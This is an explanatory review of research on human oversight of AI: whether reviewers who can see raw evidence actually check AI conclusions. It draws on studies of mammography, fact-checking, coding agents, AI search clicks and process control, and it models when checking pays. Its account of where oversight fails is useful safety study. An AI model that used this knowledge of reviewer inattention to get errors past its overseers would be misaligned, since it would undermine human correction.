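# Does giving human overseers the raw evidence make them check AI conclusions?

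## The assumption, and the steps between seeing evidence and checking it

Human oversight of AI means that a person reviews an AI system's conclusions and can reject them. Some hospitals, police forces, online platforms and software companies work this way, and the reviewer can often see the material the AI assessed on screen. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme examine the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and six weeks later with AI software that marked suspicious regions. Fourteen of the cases were cancers that the software missed. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it.

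Many plans for overseeing AI assume that a person who can see the evidence will check the AI's conclusion against it. The strong form of this assumption is that access guarantees verification, and the weak form is that access makes verification more likely. Access means that the reviewer can see the evidence, whether or not they look at it. Verification means comparing the conclusion with the evidence in a way that could lead the reviewer to reject it, so glancing at a scan after deciding to agree doesn't count.

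The mammography result is evidence against the strong form of the assumption. It doesn't test the weak form, because every reader had the images. Testing the weak form would require showing the AI's conclusion to some people with the evidence and to others without it, then comparing how many of the AI's mistakes each group catches.

Few people would explicitly defend the strong form of the assumption, but it underlies rules and designs that provide access to the evidence and go no further. In the United States, software that advises clinicians can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so avoid the device requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four criteria set out in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The last is that the software's purpose include letting the clinician "independently review the basis" for its recommendations,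 so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them. That criterion covers what the software is for and how much information it supplies, not whether clinicians actually do the review. (Software that analyses medical images is still a device, so mammography tools are not exempt.) The agency knows about the problem. Its January 2026 revision moved a warning about automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, to this criterion, as the law firm Cooley noted in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

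The European Union's AI Act has its own rule on human oversight, but the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) is sceptical that access to information is enough. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts a list of four conditions that oversight must meet to work. The reviewer needs access to the relevant information, a means of overriding the system, the authority to use it, and the intention to do the job properly.

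AI developers rely on the assumption for a different reason. They train models partly on human judgments of the models' answers, and those judgments become less dependable as models take on work that the judges could not do themselves. Research on scalable oversight aims to enable evaluators to verify models more capable than they are (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *Confirmation bias*). In one such method, debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. A judge who could not have produced an answer might still spot a passage in a source that contradicts it, so giving the judge the source seems an obvious way to help. The practical case for the weak form, from *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), is that evidence beside the AI's output takes less effort to inspect than evidence behind a link, so more people may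 inspect it.

### What counts as raw evidence

Raw evidence is the material a conclusion is about or rests on, such as a scan, a photograph, source text or code. AI systems usually deliver it along with other things that a reviewer can easily mistake for evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated the output of a fact-checking system they built at Google DeepMind into search results, verbatim quotations selected from them, reasoning about each factual claim, a judgment of whether the claim was accurate, and a confidence score.

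The reasoning, the judgment and the score all come from the model. A reader can check whether the reasoning is coherent, but coherent reasoning can support a wrong conclusion, and a score of 65% gives the reader nothing to inspect.

Selected quotations are harder to classify because the words come from the source but the AI chooses which ones to show. Jain and colleagues told their raters that the quoted text did come from the web page but might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. One claim in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. The full quotation behind the claim says that a badly placed windmill may never generate that much, but that one on a good site could do so within three years. A reviewer who saw only the part about bad sites would have found the claim well supported. Reading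 an excerpt lets a reviewer judge whether the excerpt supports the conclusion, but not whether the whole source does.

### Four steps after access

An overseer who has the evidence must still take four steps to reject a wrong conclusion: open the evidence, examine the part that matters, recognise the error, and act on it. A fix for a failure at one step can be useless at another. For example, a more convenient link to the evidence helps reviewers who don't open it, but not those whose managers forbid them to overrule the AI. Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches also raise the question of which step failed.

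The simplest failure to open evidence occurs when a user reads a chatbot's answer without clicking its links. In a UK survey that Ipsos ran for a publishers' trade body, one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links, as Reeves (2026) reported in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*. Publishers have a stake in that number, and people don't report their own habits reliably, so researchers prefer to log clicks where they can. Warren and colleagues put two documents behind boxes that participants had to click, and found that 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim they assessed. Researchers can tell from a click log that a document was on the screen, but not whether anyone read it.

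A reviewer can also open a forty-page contract and never reach the clause that matters, or have a scan on screen and never look at the tumour. For images, eye-tracking cameras record where the gaze comes to rest (a fixation) and for how long. Kundel and Nodine did this decades ago with radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, without any AI, and *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* recounts how they sorted the misses:

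- The gaze never landed on the nodule: a search error, about 30% of misses.
- The gaze came within 2.8 degrees of it for less than 600 milliseconds: a recognition error, about 25%.
- The gaze stayed longer than that, and the radiologist still did not report the nodule: a decision error, about 45%.

So in roughly seven misses out of ten, the radiologist had looked at the nodule. The distinction between recognition and decision errors is imprecise, because it depends on a single cut-off and some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, as *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out. It is easier to establish whether the radiologist looked at all, but only if researchers track gaze at the location of the abnormality. Taib and colleagues found that, for cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. This rate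 fell by about 6% while sensitivity nearly halved, but a rate for the whole reading doesn't show whether anyone looked at the tumour.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment that can show whether people recognise an error after looking at the evidence of it. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, and an automated assistant diagnosed its faults. The readings that could confirm or refute a diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and the computer logged every click. Eventually the assistant gave a wrong diagnosis. In the first experiment 18 students followed it, although 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Students who caught the mistake had spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the diagnosis, while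 those who missed it had not.

In the second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues froze the simulation right after the decision and asked each student what they had seen. Eleven had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened everything they needed. Four had opened it all but could not correctly report what it showed; three of these said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was far lower. The remaining student knew the readings contradicted the diagnosis, followed it anyway, and could give no clear reason.

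These counts are tiny, and the conditions made checking easier, since the students had trained on the system and the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis. Also, 77 of the 88 got it right. Still, the experiment shows that a person can leave a complete click log without verifying anything.

That last student failed to act, which is rare in a laboratory, where nobody has much to lose, but people in workplaces can have reasons not to act. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could change the category. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. An adviser could read the file, see that the category was wrong, and still leave it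 in place. The usual measure for this step is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change. A low rate is hard to interpret by itself, because it can result from an accurate system, an inattentive reviewer, or a reviewer who is afraid to override the system.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias and confirmation bias are common explanations for these failures. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and contrary information too little. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe, and to interpret the evidence you find in its favour, wherever the belief came from. Automation bias may lead a reviewer to accept the AI's answer, and once they hold it as their own view, confirmation bias can shape what they look for in the source.

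That possibility matters for the assumption because consulting evidence could then entrench an error. Recchia and colleagues saw something similar when they let participants research the claims in long GPT-4 answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. But confirmation bias doesn't explain every failure. Manzey and colleagues thought it unlikely in their first experiment, where the readings left little room for a favourable interpretation. They attributed the failures to inattention, with students still checking out of routine but no longer taking in what they saw.

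### Why overall accuracy can't show that anyone checked

Suppose an AI system is right on 90 items out of 100. One reviewer approves everything without reading it, which gives 90% accuracy and perfect agreement with the AI. Another reads every file, catches five of the ten errors, wrongly rejects five of the 90 correct conclusions, and is also 90% accurate. A reviewer can catch errors only in the ten items the AI got wrong, the AI-wrong cases. Overall accuracy combines these with the other 90 items, so it doesn't show how many errors the reviewer caught.

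Researchers therefore report the two groups separately. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong AI conclusion, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a correct one. Jain and colleagues compared raters with and without AI help on the 280 sentences where their fact-checker was least confident. When the AI was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments were right 86% of the time, against 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw this material did significantly worse than those without help. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

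Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues chose to use the AI's prediction in 36% of the cases where it was wrong. Some of this may not be over-reliance, because cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters working without AI made errors on 38.5% of the cases the AI got wrong. An acceptance rate therefore needs to be compared with the error rate of unaided people, to separate deference to the AI from the ordinary difficulty of the cases.

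Accuracy on AI-wrong cases can also mislead, because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100% on them. The mammography study has a milder version of this problem. With the AI, readers missed more of the cancers it had missed, but they also correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women it had wrongly flagged, up from 21% without it. Greater reluctance to call women back for tests would produce both changes, so some of the fall in sensitivity may have little to do with trust in the software.

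A human-AI team can outperform both the human and the AI without the human checking the AI's answers. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people answering hard questions with a language model's help outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, some of the gain could have come from people answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This works well unless the model is wrong about something the person doesn't know, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to handle.

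All of these measures require someone to know which AI conclusions are wrong. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows. In live work, an organisation can plant known mistakes among the real items (seeded errors) and count how many its reviewers catch. When a system is more capable than its reviewers, the most important errors may be ones that nobody can yet identify, and the seeded errors may not resemble them.

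## Theory: when checking pays, and what an unchecked approval is worth

A reviewer who can see the evidence still has to decide whether examining it is worth the time. On a cost-benefit account, the decision depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the AI's conclusion is wrong
- q, the chance that checking would reveal the error
- L, the loss the reviewer would bear if the error got through
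- c, the cost of checking

The expected benefit of a check is p × q × L, so a reviewer who weighs costs against benefits will check when

p × q × L > c

Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a check takes five minutes and reveals 60% of errors, and an uncaught error causes the reviewer 30 minutes of rework. Each check then saves the reviewer an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 30 = 0.36 minutes of rework, or about 22 seconds, so the reviewer skips it. But if the organisation would lose the equivalent of 5,000 minutes from the same error, each check saves it an average of 60 minutes, twelve times as long as the check takes. The reviewer doesn't have to be lazy or biased to skip the check, because the reviewer spends the time and the organisation gets most of the benefit.

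Access to the evidence lowers c, because the reviewer no longer has to find it. It doesn't change how often the AI is wrong, how easily a reviewer who checks can recognise an error, or how much of the loss the reviewer bears. In the example, c would have to fall from five minutes to under 22 seconds before the reviewer would check, so a link that saves two minutes of searching wouldn't be enough.

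The inequality is a simplification. Some people check because of professional pride, and a check can lead a reviewer to reject a correct conclusion. Reviewers also act on their own guess at p, which may be far from the true value.

### How errors get past people who open the evidence

Reviewers with access to the evidence can still fail at any of the four steps that follow. Suppose 90% of them open the evidence, 80% of those examine the part that matters, 60% of those recognise the error, and 90% of those act on it. They would stop 39% of errors (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9) and let 61% through. Getting everyone to open the evidence would raise the share stopped only to 43%, whereas raising recognition from 60% to 80% would raise it to 52%.

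Those rates are invented, but Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured a similar sequence. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills write short functions with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic tests. Participants could read all the code, and the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functionality. There were 71 silent defects with usable results:

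- In 65 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests.
- In 40, they checked for a risk specific to the task.
- In 35, their check produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, they recognised it.
- In 26, they fixed it. They fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%.

(The match with the invented example is a coincidence.) The biggest drop was between checking anything and checking something relevant. Many participants reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

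Some of this behaviour fits the inequality. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes", which corresponds to a small L. Participants also caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single success may have lowered their estimate of p, but the second figure comes from only six people, so it is only suggestive.

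### What an approval is worth

An approval is informative only if the reviewer approves correct conclusions more often than wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer approves 98% of its correct conclusions and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 conclusions, the reviewer approves 931 of the 950 correct ones and 45 of the 50 wrong ones. Of those 976 approved conclusions, 95.4% are correct, so an approval should raise confidence in a conclusion only from 95% to 95.4%.

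An approval multiplies the odds that a conclusion is correct by the ratio of the approval rate for correct conclusions to the rate for incorrect ones, here 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09. If the reviewer stopped 39% of errors, as in the multiplied example, an approval would raise the probability that the conclusion is correct from 95% to 96.8%. If they stopped 90%, the probability would rise to 99.5%. A reviewer who approves everything has a ratio of 1, so their approval carries no information.

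A gain of 0.4 percentage points matters only if it changes what somebody does. A hospital that acts on any conclusion it is at least 90% sure of would act whether it was 95% or 95.4% sure. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) distinguishes knowing something an algorithm has missed from having knowledge that is valuable for the decision, which requires that it change which action is best.

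This reviewer's rejections are more informative. The reviewer rejects 24 conclusions, of which five are wrong, so a rejection raises the chance of an error from 5% to 21%. That could justify checking the rejected conclusions again. If the rejections were final, though, the organisation would discard 19 correct conclusions to stop five errors, and 45 errors would still get through.

### What happens when checking gets cheaper

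Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the cost-benefit account with mazes. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, so they could check it only by solving the maze. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Checking the highlighted route takes far less work than solving a 50-by-50 maze, but only a little less than solving a 10-by-10 one.

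The highlighted route reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes and made no detectable difference on the smallest. When the researchers wrote out the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to follow, people over-relied about as much as they did with no explanation. People also over-relied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the most obvious version, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

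The maze was on the screen in every condition, so everyone had the raw evidence. The conditions differed in how much work it took to check the AI's answer against the maze and in the reward for a correct answer. This is good evidence that people with equal access to the evidence verify more when checking takes less work or the reward is larger.

It is less clear how far the result extends. The AI was wrong one time in five, and a line through a wall is unmistakable, so p and q were much higher than in many real review jobs. The cost-benefit account also doesn't specify precisely how hard a task must be before an explanation helps. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted route to reduce over-reliance on the AI in 25-by-25 mazes, but it didn't.

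Fok and Weld (2023) argue more broadly in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. They tabulated 29 results from experiments on AI explanations and looked for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The explanation allowed verification in five results, and all five showed complementary performance. Twenty-one of the other 24 did not. The remaining three did, but people in those experiments also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing.

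The split may be too neat, because Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already known. One of the five successes is the maze experiment. Another is the study by Bowman and colleagues, where deference may explain some of the gain.

Their examples still make the mechanism clear. If an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced it, such as praise for the special effects, the reader learns why the model answered as it did but has to read the whole review to find that it ends by calling the film terrible. If the question is where Einstein was born, one sentence from a trusted source is enough to check the answer. Some explanations allow verification in only one direction. A route through a maze is certainly wrong if it crosses a wall, but there may still be another way out. If the question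 is which exit is nearest, a valid route to one exit proves very little unless the reviewer can see the routes to the others.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The inequality treats p and q as independent, but in visual search studies, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

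Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same pattern among experts in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal caseload of 14 radiologists. Cancers still made up only about 1% of the cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted ones. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but any effect of motivation should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

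Making targets rare seems mainly to make people demand more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large shift in how much evidence people required (a standardised difference of 1.8) and no significant change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, so the true average shift may be smaller.

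Boredom may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether their minds were on the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the tendency to miss targets more often when they were rare.

These experiments tested how people find objects in images, which is a different task from reviewing an AI's conclusions, but an AI error is also a rare target. If the effect carries over, a more accurate AI gives reviewers less reason to check and also makes them more likely to miss an error when they do, so both p and q fall. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar "irony of automation": people find it harder to intervene reliably as a system becomes more capable, especially in rare events.

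Laboratory studies may overstate this problem, because the shift is larger when people learn after every trial whether they were right, and reviewers at work often get no such feedback. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that higher rewards for rare targets help people find them, although prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

### Not looking, or looking and not seeing

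On the cost-benefit account, people accept wrong answers because examining the evidence closely isn't worth the effort. On a rival account, the AI's answer changes what people perceive even when they do look closely. Someone who has just read that a scan is clear may take a faint shadow for normal tissue. Similarly, Fok and Weld write that people often find it convenient to explain away conflicts between an explanation and their intuitions.

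Some of the evidence fits both accounts. In five cases in the coding experiment, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. Three students in the space-capsule experiment misreported a reading they had opened. The AI's answer may have shaped what these people saw. Or, since attention also takes effort, they may have looked at the evidence without thinking about it.

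Changing the order doesn't settle the matter either. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer targets when they searched an image before seeing the computer's marks, with no increase in false alarms. Perhaps the marks could no longer influence what they saw, or could no longer lead them to stop early. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* raises early stopping as one way wrong marks could do harm. Jain and colleagues found that raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdicts and confidence scores but not when they saw only its evidence. That result is ambiguous too, because hiding the verdict removes both a source of bias in perception and a ready-made answer to accept.

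Better tests would hold one explanation fixed while varying the other:

| Test | Result if people are saving effort | Result if the AI's answer changes perception |
|---|---|---|
| Make reviewers bear more of the loss from errors | They catch more of the AI's errors | They catch about as many as before |
| Measure how long they look at the decisive evidence | Those who miss the error look briefly or not at all | Those who miss it look as long as those who catch it |
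| Have everyone describe the decisive evidence, with a reward for accuracy, after telling only half of them the AI's answer | Both groups describe it equally well | Those who know the AI's wrong answer make more mistakes |

The maze study's bonus is a version of the first test, and its result favours the effort-saving account. It is weak evidence about perception, because a line through a wall needs almost no interpretation, unlike a shadow on a scan. Eye-tracking of mammogram readers is closer to the second test, but a reader can look at a spot for a long time without paying attention to it. The third test would best distinguish between the accounts.

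*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models someone who receives AI advice, knows how reliable it is, and then decides how much more information to gather before acting. If only two states of the world are possible, such as cancer or no cancer, the advice can't make this person's decisions worse on average, however burdensome checking is. With three or more possible states, it can, because the advice may be convincing enough that the person stops gathering information they would otherwise have gathered. Their decisions then get worse, even though stopping was their best choice once the burden of checking is counted.

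So if AI advice makes people's decisions worse on average on a two-outcome task, the explanation can't only be that they knew how reliable the AI was and chose to save effort. They may have misjudged its reliability, or its answer may have distorted what they saw. This reasoning requires an average over all cases in their natural proportions, so it doesn't apply to the mammography readers' worse performance on cancers the AI missed.

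### When deferring is rational

A sensible policy can lead someone to accept a wrong answer. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. When the person is unsure, they should go with the AI, and this policy is still right on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would therefore judge reliance by whether the person or the AI was expected to do better, rather than by the outcome of each case.

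Even a reviewer who disagrees with the AI may have little reason to overrule it. If an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a person does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the AI is right in 93% of the cases where they disagree.

A person who always defers contributes nothing as an overseer. They approve right and wrong conclusions at the same rate, so someone who was 95% confident in a conclusion has no reason to be more confident after they approve it. Fok and Weld point out that a person who defers purely on the AI's track record also can't help the team do better than the AI alone.

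Both arguments are correct because they are about different goals. Someone who wants the right answer should often follow the more accurate system. An overseer's job is to find the cases where that system is wrong, and its track record can't identify them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues for weighing an AI's output with the rest of a person's evidence. This justifies human oversight on grounds of knowledge as well as morality, but it helps only if the person has other evidence strong enough to matter.

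A hunch from someone who is right 60% of the time isn't strong enough to justify overriding the AI, but a specific contradiction can be. For example, a person who could never have solved a 50-by-50 maze can still see that the proposed route goes through a wall. Overseers can also choose which cases to check. In an example from Fok and Weld, experienced photographers trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it fails. If the reviewer in the first example could pick out the cases where the AI is wrong 30% of the time, each check would be worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 30 = 5.4 minutes, slightly more than the five minutes it takes.

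## Behavioural records: do people open the evidence they are given?

People open nearly all the evidence an AI system offers them in some settings and almost none in others. The cost-benefit account predicts some of this variation, since following a link to an outside page takes more effort than opening a box on the same screen. How people understand their job also seems to matter. Even when people open all the evidence, many still miss the AI's mistakes.

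### Evidence on the same page

Warren and colleagues recorded some of the highest rates of people opening the evidence. Their 208 crowdworkers each assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking sites such as Snopes. Each claim came with a true-or-false prediction from a mid-sized language model, a certainty score, and two boxes that revealed evidence documents when clicked. The prediction was wrong on half the claims.

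The researchers also randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the score. Crossing these groups with right or wrong predictions and high or low certainty gave a 3 × 2 × 2 design.

Only three of the 208 participants opened neither document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. The explanations made people less thorough. Among participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened both documents every time, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so some participants may have felt they had already seen the important parts.

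Participants without an explanation opened the most evidence but didn't catch noticeably more errors. They accepted 36% of the wrong predictions, against 39% and 32% in the other two groups, and the differences were not significant. Reading the documents may still have helped, because the explanations may have made up for the documents that people didn't open. The explanations pointed to specific passages, and one participant wrote that they sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic.

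Across all three groups, participants used 35.7% of the wrong predictions and 73.4% of the right ones, so their approval roughly doubled the odds that a prediction was correct. If an AI were right 95% of the time and reviewers approved its conclusions at these rates, an approved conclusion would have about a 97.5% chance of being correct. But everyone in the experiment could open the documents, so the result doesn't show how much having them helped participants tell right predictions from wrong ones.

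Participants also reported which information they had used for each decision. Those who trusted the AI more said they used the evidence less, though the correlation was modest (r = −0.29). People may have checked the documents because they distrusted the AI, as one participant suggested ("I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed"). But participants rated their trust only at the end, so they may instead have lost trust because the documents contradicted the AI. The correlation is also based on what participants said they used, not on the log of what they opened.

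Several features of the design encouraged people to open the documents:

- The text was in the same window, so nobody had to visit another site.
- Participants chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research", which made judging the AI their explicit task.
- They had five minutes per claim, which discouraged them from researching it elsewhere and left the two documents as the obvious way to check.
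- After each decision, the researchers asked what it was based on and listed evidence as one of the options, which may have reminded people to look at it next time.

Warren and colleagues introduced the time limit and the choice of answers partly to draw attention back to the AI's output. In early trials, participants had unlimited time and had to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The two changes may therefore have reduced reading as well as encouraging it. Warren and colleagues also excluded 22 people who failed more than one attention or memory check. The 64% is probably higher than it would be among people using an AI system for their own purposes.

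### Evidence behind a link

People opened much less evidence when it was on other websites. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong, half included an explanation, and half came with three links to sources.

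Participants clicked at least one link in 22% to 28% of the tasks that included links, depending on the type of answer. Sixty-one percent of participants (189) never clicked a link, while 15% (45) clicked in all four tasks that included links. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, about 1% of participants opened nothing and 64% opened everything.

The extra effort of following a link is a plausible reason for the gap, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. Warren and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt fact-checking was a higher-stakes task. They also note that in an earlier experiment with health questions, people clicked only about 7% of the time, so a serious subject isn't enough by itself to make people click often.

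People may also open sources more often when they are being watched. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while they answered questions using ChatGPT. Their rate of clicking on sources was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. They could also ask ChatGPT follow-up questions, so the difference isn't purely an effect of being watched.

Kim and colleagues varied whether the links were present, so their experiment tests the weak form of the assumption, that access makes verification more likely. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, 31.8% of participants answered correctly with links and 21.8% without them. When Theta was wrong but gave an explanation, the figures were 23.1% and 17.2%. Links also slightly increased accuracy when Theta was right. Access to sources therefore reduced over-reliance, but participants with access still accepted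 roughly seven in ten of the wrong answers.

These scores of around 20%, which look like those of people working without help, may partly reflect the questions used. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, and Theta's false answers often sounded more plausible than its true ones. People might do better on questions where their first guess was less misleading.

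Participants who clicked did better than those who didn't:

| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links offered | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Links offered, none clicked | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Links offered, at least one clicked | 81.7% | 37.0% |

Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or more suspicious to begin with. The sources probably explain part of the difference, since 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source. But even participants who opened a source answered incorrectly in 63% of the cases where Theta was wrong, although Kim and colleagues had found the sources relevant and generally accurate. Some participants may have opened a page that didn't settle the question, and others may have missed the answer on the right page.

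Links can also reassure people who never open them. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of seven, although participants clicked a link in only 28% of those tasks. Part of the rise may have come from people who had found the correct answer, but several participants said the presence of sources alone made an answer more credible. Adding citations to make checking easier may therefore also make some users feel less need to check.

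### Everyday use of AI search

People click far less in everyday use than in these experiments. Many Google search pages show an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, with links to sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults who had consented to tracking. They clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. According to an earlier Pew Research Center report on the same data, *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, so a shortage of links doesn't explain the low click rate.

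The 1% is approximate. Chapekis and colleagues inferred each click from the next page a person visited, and could match it only to the first three sources in a summary. They also reran the searches the following month to see which ones produced summaries, and Google may have changed some results by then. Still, the true rate would be near the 22% to 28% in the experiment by Kim and colleagues only if Chapekis and colleagues had missed most of the clicks.

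People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when the page had a summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The difference persisted after the researchers accounted for the query's length and form and for differences between users. But the comparison was observational, and summaries might appear more often for questions that need no further reading.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension that hid Google's AI summaries for a randomly chosen group. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results per search when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a reduction of 38%. (An Indian School of Business article on the same experiment, *AI Summaries in Search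 and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, gives the reduction as 39.8%.) Hiding the summaries made no difference to how satisfied people were with their searches.

Someone who searches without a summary often has to read a source to get an answer. With a summary, they already have an answer, so reading a source becomes an optional check, and many people skip it even though the sources are as accessible as before. This drop in reading is a different effect from failing to click a citation.

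Chatbot sessions also rarely lead to visits to outside websites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied American desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was introducing web search to ChatGPT. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to at least one visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% never visited an outside site from it during the study. The monthly share of sessions with a visit rose from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7%, and it may have changed since.

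These figures partly reflect what people use ChatGPT for. Some sessions involved no web search, and some tasks, such as rewriting an email, give people no source to open. Shi and colleagues couldn't see the prompts, so they roughly inferred the task from the other sites people visited around the same time. The share of sessions with an outside visit was 13.6% when people were browsing software development sites and 12.9% when they were browsing academic sites, but among the lowest when they were browsing reference sites.

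People also click links for reasons other than checking, such as to buy something, use a tool or read more about a subject. The share of Google visits in which someone opened a cited source to verify the summary is therefore probably lower than 1%.

The records suggest that people won't routinely consult sources just because an interface displays them. But most searches have low stakes, so skipping the sources is often reasonable. A reviewer with a professional duty to check might behave quite differently.

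### Operators trained to check

Experiments on process control are closer to that situation, because the operator's job includes checking the automation. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used an earlier version of the space-capsule simulation. They warned their 23 engineering students that the simulation's automated assistant could fail and told them to cross-check the system.

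For each fault, the researchers worked out which readings an operator should consult to verify the diagnosis. A student's verification score was the share of those readings they opened before ordering a repair. Over the first nine faults, when the assistant's diagnoses were all correct, students opened 60% of the relevant readings on average.

The assistant gave a false diagnosis for the last fault, and 74% of the students accepted it. About 20% of those who accepted it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Students who rejected the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

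In the first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2012), 14 students worked without an assistant and 42 worked with one of three versions of it, which differed in how much of the repair they automated. Students with an assistant opened 93.5% of the readings strictly necessary to verify its diagnoses. Students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. The 93.5% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 60%, which counted all the relevant readings.

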